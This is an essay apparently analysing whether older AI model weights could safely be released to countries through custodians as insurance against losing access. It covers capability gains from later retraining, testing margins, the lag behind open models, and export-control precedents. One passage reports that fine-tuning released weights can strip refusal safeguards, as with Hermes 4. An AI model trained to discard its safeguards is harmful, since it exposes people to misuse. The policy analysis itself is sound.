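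These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the inventors of a technique tend to report the tests on which it does best. A more recent estimate falls in the same range. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o's original training would have needed around ten times as much computation for it to match o1 on three mathematics and science tests.

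### Newer models improve too

A technique that improves an old model will usually improve a newer one as well, but it can still make the old model dangerous. On the scale used earlier, each tenfold increase in training computation adds one point. Suppose an old model scores 9, the newest one scores 11, and someone finds a technique that improves both as much as a tenfold increase in computation would. The models now score 10 and 12. The old model is still two points behind, so it has regained none of its relative value. But if models become dangerous at 10 points, the old one is now dangerous.

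Llama's history mostly supports the objection. The commenter conceded that the example hardly mattered in practice, because R1 was already free to download and much cheaper to run. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, while R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. By August 2025, Hermes 4 trailed the newer version of R1 on all three tests in the table and only slightly beat a much smaller model from Alibaba.

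For a short time, though, retraining restored some of Llama's relative value. In April 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked LN-Ultra, which was built on nine-month-old Llama weights, as the most capable open model. On the same tests, LN-Ultra was about level with o1, which OpenAI had released in full the previous December. A custodian who had judged Llama's worth by its original scores would have greatly underestimated it.

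The outcome without R1 is less certain. The commenter thought Llama would have become the best open reasoning model. But R1 generated NVIDIA's reasoning examples, so NVIDIA would have needed another model to generate them. Gemini might have worked, since Muennighoff and colleagues could collect its reasoning through Google's service. Developers can make this kind of copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning.

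The old model's rank doesn't matter to someone who wants to use it for harm, because retraining has raised its absolute capability. The same retraining can also weaken its safeguards. On Nous's own test of how often a model complies with requests that AI models typically refuse, Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7 and Hermes 4 scored 57.1. Nous wanted a model that refused less, and anyone else with the weights can train for the same result.

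More recently, Z.ai quickly improved GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, starting from weights that were already public. Most holders of GLM-5.2 lack Z.ai's skills and computing power, but tests of GLM-5.2 in June could not have shown how much more capable Z.ai would soon make the same base model.

LN-Ultra added little risk because R1 was already free to download. But if the makers of open models keep removing hacking skills, as Moonshot did, an older closed model, if released, might become the best starting point for anyone who wants to train those skills further.

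### What a test at release can show

A safety test shows what the testers could get a model to do with the techniques they had, so its result is a lower bound on what the model may be able to do later. Davidson and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2023 and advised testers to use the best enhancements available, then add a safety buffer so that protective measures start before the model reaches the level that causes concern. Their example was Anthropic's policy at the time, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the danger threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

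A lower pass mark would not have helped with Llama, because it scored zero on AIME 2025. LN-Ultra, which was built from Llama, still reached 72.5. When a test is too hard for a model, the score doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding.

A margin in training computation avoids this problem. Testers would ask what a model trained with, say, ten times more computation could do, and treat the old weights as if they could do it too. Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning supports a margin of at least tenfold, since that single advance was worth about that much. Davidson and colleagues think that cheap improvements can match ten to a hundred times more training computation, which suggests a margin of up to a hundredfold. They also suspect that improvements add less when combined, and nobody has measured how much a model gains from several years of improvements. A hundredfold margin is therefore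 justified mostly by caution, which seems right when one mistake could be catastrophic.

Such a margin can be converted into time. Frontier developers use about five times more training computation each year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as a further sixfold increase. Together these give a 30-fold improvement a year, so a tenfold margin equals about eight months of frontier progress (log 10 / log 30 = 0.68 years) and a hundredfold margin about sixteen. Custodians would therefore judge old weights by what frontier models could do eight to sixteen months after the weights were new. These numbers are rough because the sixfold figure is very uncertain and already includes some gains from post-training.

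An eight-month margin would have covered Llama's gains from retraining on these mathematics and science tests. Llama was about level with the best closed models when it was released, and retraining raised it to the level of o1, whose full version came out less than five months after Llama. The margin may not cover what people could do with Llama using the techniques of late 2026.

The commenter's proposal, to use training computation to measure what has spread, works less well for models released several years apart. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took less than a sixth of Llama's computation, yet it came close to GPT-5. If the computation needed to catch up falls each year as fast as *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, a limit based on computation alone would soon restrict the wrong models. Computation is more useful for comparing models from the same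 period, where a larger training run suggests that a model may be capable of more than its scores show.

Waiting before release reduces the uncertainty, because custodians can test the weights again using what people have learned since. Outside testers had no recipe for making Llama reason at length in July 2024, but they had two detailed ones by August 2025. Testers would need to try several, since results depend heavily on the recipe. Cogito 405B, another reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 405B, scored 40.8 on AIME 2024 in Nous's tests, half of Hermes 4's score.

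Even a thorough test on the day of decryption can't account for enhancements discovered later. One reply to Nesov suggested that lasting memory, or the ability to keep learning during use, could be the next such enhancement. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can use a smaller safety buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and cuts off risky enhancements. Custodians can't do that for weights they have decrypted, so their buffer has to cover every technique that anyone finds for as long as copies exist.

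## Would older weights protect a country against being cut off?

Older weights are safe to give away once anyone can download an equally good model, but by then the recipient hardly needs them. Younger weights would give the recipient something it could not get elsewhere, so the supplier gives something up by sharing them. The weights' usefulness therefore depends on how old they are when custodians decrypt them (the release age) and how long open-weight models take to match closed ones (the matching lag).

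### Release age against matching lag

Let the release age be *a* months and the matching lag *L* months. On the day a country loses access, the best weights it holds are as good as the frontier was *a* months earlier. The best free model is as good as the frontier was *L* months earlier. The weights are therefore ahead by

*L* − *a* months.

After the cut-off, the weights stay the same while open models keep improving. At the usual pace, an open model catches up with the weights *L* − *a* months later. If *a* is larger than *L*, the open model was better from the start.

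The lowest estimate of the lag is four months, which Epoch AI reports for general ability, and the highest is eight to ten months, which *How far behind are open models?* reports for private tests. The table shows how many months of advantage the weights would give.

| Release age | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 months | 1 | 4 | 7 |
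| 6 months | none | 1 | 4 |
| 9 months | none | none | 1 |
| 12 months | none | none | none |

A country that wanted a three-month advantage would need one-month-old weights if the lag were four months, and seven-month-old weights if it were ten. Few suppliers would share a model after one month, and nobody knows a particular model's lag in advance.

These figures are also best cases, because they apply only if a model has just reached the release age when the cut-off comes. If the supplier launches a major model every four months and the release age is three months, the newest weights the country holds could be three to seven months old. With a lag of seven months, a country cut off just before the next model reached the release age would have no advantage.

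The range could widen, though. Chinese developers make most of the best open models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. If the gap were fourteen months, even year-old weights would be worth having.

A country that already rents a model gains certainty of access by holding the weights, but no new abilities. The supplier loses part of its lead only if the weights leak or the recipient uses them to compete with it. So the two could agree on a deal at the younger release ages, if the supplier trusts the recipient to guard the weights.

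A cautious release age might provide little protection, as the models of June 2026 show. With a release age of three months, the newest Opus model that custodians could have decrypted on 12 June was Opus 4.6, from February. There would have been little reason to use it, because Anthropic was still selling the newer Opus 4.8.

If the order had covered every American model instead, Opus 4.6 would still have been worth having for some programming and some longer tasks. It did better on those than GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released four days into the cut-off. The two models were roughly equal on hacking tasks.

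### What an older closed model might add

Where a model comes from matters to some governments. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that if Europe turned to Chinese AI, it would replace its dependence on the United States with one that was probably deeper and harder to contest.

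That argument is weaker for weights than for services. Once a ministry had downloaded a Chinese model or decrypted an American one, neither country could withdraw it. In either case, the ministry would have to wait for the next release. But a defence ministry may have rules against Chinese models whatever their merits. Its best free substitute is then an American or European model, with a lag on general ability of about six months instead of three. This makes the useful range about three months wider.

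A custody agreement could also settle the legal terms. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out that open models come with licences, and that the licence for Meta's Llama prohibits most military uses. They don't think defence planning should rest on a model that a country may lose the legal right to use. Governments could write the right to use the model into the agreement before they place the weights in custody.

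Continuity is a more practical benefit. People who build a system on a model write instructions for it, connect it to their tools and learn where it fails, and much of this work may not carry over to another model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a writer quoted in ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lost a software project that had been progressing well. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were still available but much less accurate at the task.

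Old weights would not have saved that project, because it needed a model that was three days old. They only keep systems running that already use an old model. A government could plan for this by building hospital or tax systems only on models whose weights it already holds, and using newer models for work that can be interrupted. Those hospital or tax systems would work somewhat less well every day, but the government would never have to rebuild them in an emergency.

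An older closed model is also more useful for tasks where open models trail furthest, which in tests by Epoch AI include hacking and visual reasoning. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may gain a clear lead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users. It predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, such as back-office work. A country that wants a fallback for tasks like processing forms can probably download an open model.

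Unfortunately, the tasks with the longest lag include finding and exploiting software flaws. The skills that would make an old closed model most useful to the recipient's cyber defenders would also make it most dangerous if stolen.

### The computers to run it

A country that holds the weights still needs the chips to run them. Developers of closed models rarely say how large their models are, but Tunguz, a venture investor, gives the size of the open model Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading one copy would take 35 chips.

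One copy might be enough for a small ministry, but a national service would probably need hundreds. Two hundred copies would occupy 7,000 chips. Abecassis and colleagues put the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, and that of the United States at 1,079,000. This one fallback would therefore take about 9% of the non-American total.

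Larger countries could manage this. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 each by 2027. Smaller countries mostly rent their computing, often from American companies, and a government that can order a developer to switch off a model might also order a cloud company to stop running it. Chips are another weak point because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, in practice they come from American companies. A country that was cut off could keep using the chips it already owned, but it might be unable to replace them.

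Open models and old weights both need computers to run, so that need is a reason to prefer renting to either, but not a reason to prefer open models to old weights. Old weights may cost more to run, however. At advertised prices, the open models that British testers examined were much cheaper than the closed models they matched.

### Three weeks without access, or two years

The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days. With a release age of three months and a lag of seven months, the weights start four months ahead of the best free model. In an 18-day cut-off, they stay ahead throughout, by an average of 3.7 months. In a two-year cut-off, they are ahead for only the first four months, and their advantage averaged over the two years is a third of a month, or about ten days.

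A recipient could get the full benefit in a short cut-off only if the weights were already running. Otherwise, custodians would have to meet, agree that the conditions were met and combine their shares. Engineers would then have to load the model, test it and connect it to the systems that had stopped. If all that took two weeks, the fallback would cover only the last four days of an 18-day cut-off.

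The custodians would also have to decide without knowing how long the cut-off would last. If they decrypted a model on the first day of a dispute that ended on the eighteenth, the recipient would keep the weights permanently because of a brief interruption. If they had waited 30 days to be sure, they would never have decrypted the model in June. Releasing weights on a regular schedule avoids this problem because the recipient can set everything up in advance, but the supplier then gives away each model even if no cut-off ever comes.

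A fallback model can become obsolete within two years. Suppose a country had received the weights of OpenAI's o1 when the full version came out in December 2024, and then lost all access to American models. The following month, DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well on many tests. Today the country would have little reason to run o1, which is 24 months behind the frontier, because anyone can download a model that is three months behind.

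So in a long cut-off, a country's main protection is the continuing supply of new open models, and stored weights matter only if that supply also fails. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press developers not to publish open models as the models approach dangerous levels of capability. Fear of those capabilities could also lead a government to cut off foreign users, so a country might lose rented models and new open ones at about the same time. The matching lag would then have no upper limit, and even fairly old weights could remain the country's best model for years.

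Older weights would help a country a little in a short cut-off if it had prepared to use them, and very little in a long one while open models kept improving. They would help most in the unlikely case that the country was cut off and new open models also stopped arriving. A country might reasonably acquire older weights if they cost little, but it should first download the best open models and secure the computers to run them, which it would also need for the older weights.

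### Withholding the next model

A supplier cannot take back weights it has already supplied, but it can withhold later ones. If custodians release a model every few months, they can refuse future models to a recipient that leaks a file, passes it to a third country or uses it for something forbidden.

This penalty is slower and weaker than switching a model off. A recipient that stops receiving new weights falls a month further behind every month, but only until free models overtake the weights it holds and it can switch to those. Its total loss is therefore the lag of free models minus the release age, or *L* − *a* months. With a release age of three months and a lag of seven, the penalty takes four months to reach full strength, and then leaves the recipient four months further behind than it would have been. If the release age is longer than the lag, withholding the next model leaves the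 recipient no further behind on general ability.

Chicago Policy Review similarly argues that American leverage from access in general will last only while the capability gap makes that access valuable. The threat of withholding the next model might make a government report incidents or protect its copy. It would not stop a criminal who had stolen a copy, because criminals would not have been given the next model anyway.

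Scholars of foreign investment have studied how a supplier's power changes after it has delivered something it cannot take back. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains a theory that the economist Raymond Vernon set out in 1971. A mining company has the stronger position before it invests, because it can go elsewhere and has skills that the host country lacks. Once it has built the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, add conditions or take the mine over. Local firms may by then have learned to run it. According to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), Vernon summed up the host's attitude after entry in his last book as "What have you done for me lately?" He called the original agreement an "obsolescing bargain" because it becomes obsolete once the company has invested.

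Decrypted weights are like the mine because the supplier's power over them ends when it delivers them. But the theory works much less well when the company has something new to offer each year. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, using the parent company's share of ownership to measure who had won the bargain. He found no built-in tendency for manufacturers to lose their power as mining and oil companies had. He concluded that where technology kept changing, the company's position would weaken very slowly and might even improve.

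Vernon had seen this himself. Kobrin notes that oil companies regained some of their power when production moved into deep water and needed more advanced technology. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign firms in India between 1973 and 1985, which found that the more technology-intensive firms were better at keeping their original terms over the long run.

A company that supplies AI models has a further advantage over these firms. It still has its own copy of a model if a government keeps the weights, whereas a firm loses a factory that a government seizes. The supplier therefore has less to lose if the recipient breaks the agreement, and it can offer new models to a recipient that honors it.

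The theory is also weak here because it only covers a company's dealings with a government. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, argues that home and host governments now bargain with each other first, and that the rules they agree on shape what companies can negotiate. The events of June fit this version better, since the Commerce Department made Anthropic drop foreign customers it wanted to keep.

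### Iran's F-14s

The best-known case of a supplier withholding support for something it could not take back is that of Iran's F-14 fighter jets. Iran ordered 80 of them from the United States in the 1970s, with spare parts and replacement engines for ten years, according to The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats*. The first arrived in January 1976, and 79 had been delivered by the time a revolution overthrew the Shah three years later. Iran, which had been one of the United States' closest allies, became an enemy. President Carter then imposed sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

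The CIA's *Iran* (May 1980) predicted that few, if any, of the aircraft would be airworthy after the end of that year. Iraq invaded in September, and Iran flew its F-14s throughout the eight-year war. Iran claimed that they shot down at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, of which The Space Review counts 55 as confirmed.

The embargo did reduce the number of F-14s Iran could fly. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimated that about 30 of Iran's 76 F-14s were operational in September 1980, and only 10 to 15 of its 70 in mid-1984. Parts were "almost impossible to obtain". The new regime had also purged many of the pilots, and some ground crew were sabotaging aircraft, so the embargo was not the only cause. Iranian engineers took parts from some F-14s to keep others flying, and the CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984) suggested they might have been getting better at it. Farzin Nadimi,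 an analyst quoted in Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), thinks 20 to 30 were operational during the war.

Smugglers supplied more parts for decades. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had them torn apart to keep parts from reaching Iran. About ten of Iran's F-14s may still have been working when Israel bombed them in March 2026. A former F-14 officer told NPR that by then the aircraft "would have no chance" against an F-35.

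Withholding parts reduced Iran's F-14 fleet, but far more slowly than the United States expected, and never made the aircraft harmless. By the end, the F-14 was well behind the newest American fighters, but Iran had used it against Iraq, not the United States. An outdated model could likewise be dangerous to anyone with weaker defences than its maker.

Withholding new weights would be weaker still, because weights have no parts to wear out. A copy of Opus 4.6 would work as well in 2046 as it does now. The chips that run it would wear out, so cutting off a country's supply of chips would most resemble the embargo on Iran. Iran also shows how fast a recipient's government can change. A supplier that released two-year-old weights to a friendly government could not rely only on its judgement of that government, because the next one would inherit the weights.

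### The dependence comes back

The supplier can still withhold the next model, which is the problem the recipient was trying to solve. Abecassis and colleagues describe countries without frontier AI as choosing between dependency and weakness. They can rely on foreign systems and accept that the supplier may exploit this, or limit their use and fall behind. Old weights leave a country with some of both problems, because it is always behind by at least the release age and has to stay on good terms with the supplier to avoid falling further behind.

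The arrangement still has one important advantage over renting, which is that today's systems keep running if the supplier withholds the next weights. The recipient then has months to find an alternative, whereas a supplier that switches off a rented model can stop a hospital's systems overnight. The loss is gradual and, as long as developers keep releasing open models, limited.

The supplier also takes a risk each time it uses this power. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that every unpredictable pause in American access risks pushing developers and governments towards a rival's technology. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were thinking, "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere is a Canadian AI company that would benefit from such a shift.

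A fixed schedule could reduce the dependence further if the supplier deposited an encrypted copy of each model with custodians on launch day. When a dispute began, the custodians would already have every model launched so far, including those too young to open. With a release age of three months, the newest of these would be due for release three months into the cut-off. Open models would not match it until month seven, so the weights would keep the country ahead of open models for up to seven months instead of four. In general, depositing at launch extends the protection from *L* − *a* months to *L* months, provided the release age *a* is shorter than the lag *L*.

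The protection depends on who holds the shares of the key. If opening a file requires the supplier's share, the supplier can refuse, so the schedule is only a promise. If the recipients hold enough shares to open the file themselves, they can do so without waiting three months, and no sensible supplier would deposit a new frontier model on those terms.

Neutral custodians could help with this. Suppose the supplier holds one share of the key, three recipients hold one each and three neutral parties hold one each, and any five of the seven can open the file. The supplier cannot block a release, because the other six have enough shares. The recipients cannot open a file early without at least two of the neutral parties. The scheme then depends on whether the neutral parties would resist pressure from a superpower to release a file early or to withhold it. Somebody would also have to check each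 model before encryption, since the recipients could not otherwise tell whether the encrypted file contained the promised weights.

Sharing one file among several recipients also makes it harder for the supplier to cut off just one. To punish one country by stopping deposits, the supplier would have to punish them all. If it kept making deposits, the other recipients could pass the weights to the country it wanted to exclude. Abecassis and colleagues expect a similar effect in a jointly owned project, where members' different interests would make blanket withholding hard to sustain.

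However the shares are divided, a company can still decline to deposit its next model, and its government can still forbid the deposit. Since June, American officials have treated remote access to a model as an export, and they would presumably treat sending its encrypted weights abroad the same way. Recipients can count on only the models already in the vault, and if the lags measured so far hold, free models would match the newest of those in four to ten months.

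## Who has already released older technology and held back the newest?

In the 1990s, the United States released older computer technology while holding back the newest, and it has recently done the same with AI chips. Several AI developers have also published older or weaker models while keeping their best ones closed. The computer policy is the most useful precedent because enough time has passed to see what happened.

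### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The United States has restricted exports of powerful computers since the 1940s, chiefly to slow rivals' work on nuclear weapons, code-breaking and submarine detection. In 1991 it agreed with Japan, its main competitor in building the fastest machines, to require special safeguards for exports above 195 Mtops (195 million theoretical operations a second). As computers improve, a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary machines. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested tying them to an index of performance. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged the visiting President Clinton to lift the controls, because the company's workstations were now powerful enough to be covered by them.

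The US government then paid for a study of where the limit should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, looked for a lower and an upper bound, since a useful limit had to lie between them. The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that sold in such large numbers, through so many dealers, that the government could no longer keep it from a determined buyer. They assumed that a computer reached this point about two years after its launch, which is in effect a release age. The upper bound came from the least demanding military task that needed a computer faster than the lower bound.

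In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, still below two groups of military tasks that began at about 7,000 and 10,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The room for export controls was shrinking because the minimum computing needed for each task did not rise. Designing the F-22 fighter, for example, took a certain amount of computing. Engineers used more when they could get it, but the minimum for a problem of a given size stayed the same, or fell as algorithms improved. Once uncontrollable computers passed that minimum, export controls could no longer deny a rival the computing it needed, however fast the newest supercomputers were. According to Goodman and colleagues, this had already happened with the design of a nuclear weapon that would explode. American laboratories still bought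 the fastest machines to make weapons safer and simulate tests, but those uses would matter much less to a new nuclear state.

Old weights stay dangerous for the same reason. Goodman and colleagues made an argument from marginal risk, concluding that controlling such computers was futile, not that the computers were harmless.

The government raised its limits in January 1996 and kept raising them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the later increases. The table shows the fastest computer that an exporter could send to countries such as Russia and China without an individual licence. The first three figures are for civilian buyers, because military buyers faced lower limits until 2000.

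| Decision | Limit (Mtops) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The assumption that computers would age quickly was correct. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so within eight years a machine at the 1996 limit had become an ordinary office computer.

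### What the computer limits got wrong

The government was much less careful about what buyers could do with the machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that computers at these speeds were uncontrollable. The government had also asked the team to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers. The team did not, and its principal author said the data did not exist. The government raised the limits anyway, without analysing the threat.

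GAO also disputed that buyers could easily get equivalent machines elsewhere. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The claim that the machines were "available anyway" therefore depended heavily on buyers getting American machines through resale. A custodian of model weights can check availability more easily, by looking for an equally good open-weight model to download.

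Later decisions followed the market even more closely. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, and the new limit of 190,000 Mtops exactly matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of those chips.

Some buyers got around even the looser rules. IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia pleaded guilty in 1998 to breaking export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, after 17 computers had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who count 16 computers, report that Russia agreed after two years of negotiation to move them to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army obtained a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence, which was back in the United States by November. In both cases American officials could identify the machines, find them and negotiate over them,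 but they would not have that remedy for a copied file.

Computers below the limit also became more useful to weapons designers as the designers learned more. India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998. The next month, the US Department of Energy concluded that both countries might now make better use of computers rated at only 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops, because they had test data to feed into their simulations. Llama similarly became more useful once people knew how to train it to reason.

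Owners could also upgrade a computer by adding processors, or link several together. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 follow-up by the Stanford researchers, discusses a proposal to judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach after upgrades, instead of its speed when exported. Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer for AI models follows the same logic. Linking was harder to deal with, because a network of uncontrolled computers could do some of the work of a controlled one. By 2001, GAO and two expert panels wanted to abandon Mtops as a measure for export control.

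American companies kept their lead in processors for decades while selling China older and ordinary technology, but the sales did not keep China from serious military use. In November 2010 Tianhe-1A, a Chinese military university's supercomputer built with Intel and Nvidia chips, topped the world ranking. In 2015 the Commerce Department cut the university off from American chips because it believed the university's supercomputers were being used for work on nuclear explosives.

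### AI chips: a couple of generations behind

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected what he called the earlier "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and similar technologies.

The US chip controls of October 2022 set fixed limits that did not rise as better chips came out. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, stayed off the Chinese market long after Nvidia had replaced it twice.

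This makes more sense for chips than for most products, because a company can train a new model on old chips and make up for their slower speed by buying more of them, though this takes extra electricity and engineering. A chip's age is therefore a poor guide to what enough of them could produce. Quantity helps less with old weights, because a thousand copies of a weak model do not add up to a frontier model, although they can do a great deal of work.

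The Trump administration moved back towards the sliding scale. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened, by calling it only the company's fourth-best. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has been on sale since 2024. According to its specifications, it is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at standard AI calculations and a little under half as fast as its successor, the B200. The administration kept the newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, off the Chinese market.

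In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote this into its rules. It would review applications to sell chips of the H200's class to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. A seller's shipments to China could not exceed half its shipments of the same product to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Chinese officials held up imports early that year and urged companies to buy domestic chips, partly because they did not want to depend on a supplier that had cut them off before.

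The H200 decision means the US government now accepts that even its main rival may have the previous generation of a strategic technology. But besides the chips' age, the government relies on being able to cap their number, inspect them in transit and stop the next shipment. A quota on model weights would be meaningless, because one copy can be used to make any number of others. The decision is therefore a precedent for sharing older technology, but not for giving up control of it.

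### A limit that rose with open models

The closest official precedent is a US export rule that covered both chips and model weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covers weights "for certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses.

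It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less computation than the published model that had used the most. If *C* is the computation behind that published model, a company needed a licence to export a closed model's weights only above

max(10²⁶, *C*).

When the rule came out, the largest well-known open model was Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the limit was 10²⁶. If someone had then published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the limit would have tripled at once, without any review by officials, and every closed model below the new limit would have become free to export. This avoided the delay in updating the computer limits, which the government changed only after industry complained.

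The reasoning was sound because it rested on marginal risk. But the rule measured computation rather than ability, so it would have loosened controls too much in some cases and too little in others. Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 3 at several times 10²⁶ calculations. If xAI had published the model's weights, the rule would have lifted controls on more capable closed models trained with less computation. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5, but its training run was far too small to raise the limit.

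The floor of 10²⁶ might also have missed important models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If that is right, the rule would never have covered GPT-5.

The mechanism was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies with new requirements and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Those complaints were mainly about chips, for which the rule set national quotas, and did not address whether a limit on weights should rise as open models advance.

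Under the rule, a company whose old model had fallen below the limit could send the weights abroad but did not have to.

### Developers who publish late

Some developers have voluntarily published older weights. In 2019, OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 over fears of spam and offensive text, then published the weights nine months later. This was an early test of delaying a release for safety, though a mild one, since GPT-2 could do little by today's standards. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3.

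Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has come closest to releasing older models on a regular schedule. It published Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after introducing it. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk described as "our best model last year". Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes his promise that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", and Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reports the same pledge. That put the release around February 2026, when Grok 3 would be a year old.

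That month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether Grok 3 would be made openly available, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). But the latest Grok model xAI has openly released is apparently still Grok 2.5. If so, Grok 3 is now more than nine months late.

| Model | Introduced | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
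| Grok-1 (xAI) | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | April 2024 | July 2024 | 96 days |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | 2024 | August 2025 | 8 to 12 months |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | Promised for February 2026 | Apparently still closed |
| Llama Behemoth (Meta) | April 2025 | Never | No release |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 2026 | By October 2026 | Two weeks planned |

Grok 3's value had surely fallen enough by February 2026 for xAI to release it. Kimi K2.5 was stronger and already available to download, and xAI had moved on to the Grok 4 series. Keeping the promise would have reduced the company's lead very little, but it still missed the date. This is the most discouraging precedent for a country that wants insurance, because ageing left the developer with little to lose from the release but gave it no reason to go through with it. The licence for Grok 2.5 was also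 less generous than the one for Grok-1. Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle, noted that the Grok 2.5 licence contained "some anti-competitive terms".

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before launching the closed GPT-5, and approved the release partly because the model was behind the best closed models. But gpt-oss was a new model that OpenAI trained for publication, so it could choose the size, training data and safeguards with that in mind. The release is a precedent for staying behind the frontier, but not for releasing a former flagship, which its developer built on the assumption that the weights would remain private.

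Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, but delays of that length are common. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. RedMonk thinks that safety reviews explained most of the early delays and that commercial motives are now much more likely. A custodian who counted a two-week delay as evidence of caution would have to explain how it differed from the normal gap.

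A developer's release policy can change, as Meta's did. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, released those of the largest Llama 3.1 model 96 days after announcing it, and never released Behemoth's. In spring 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and called it unsuitable for open release. A country that expected Meta to continue its 2023 practice would have been wrong by 2025.

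### Why retired models stay closed

Age alone has not been enough for the leading developers to publish the weights of their early flagship models. OpenAI has never published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, although GPT-3 dates from 2020 and people can now run better models on a laptop. Storage is not the obstacle. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to let anyone else have them.

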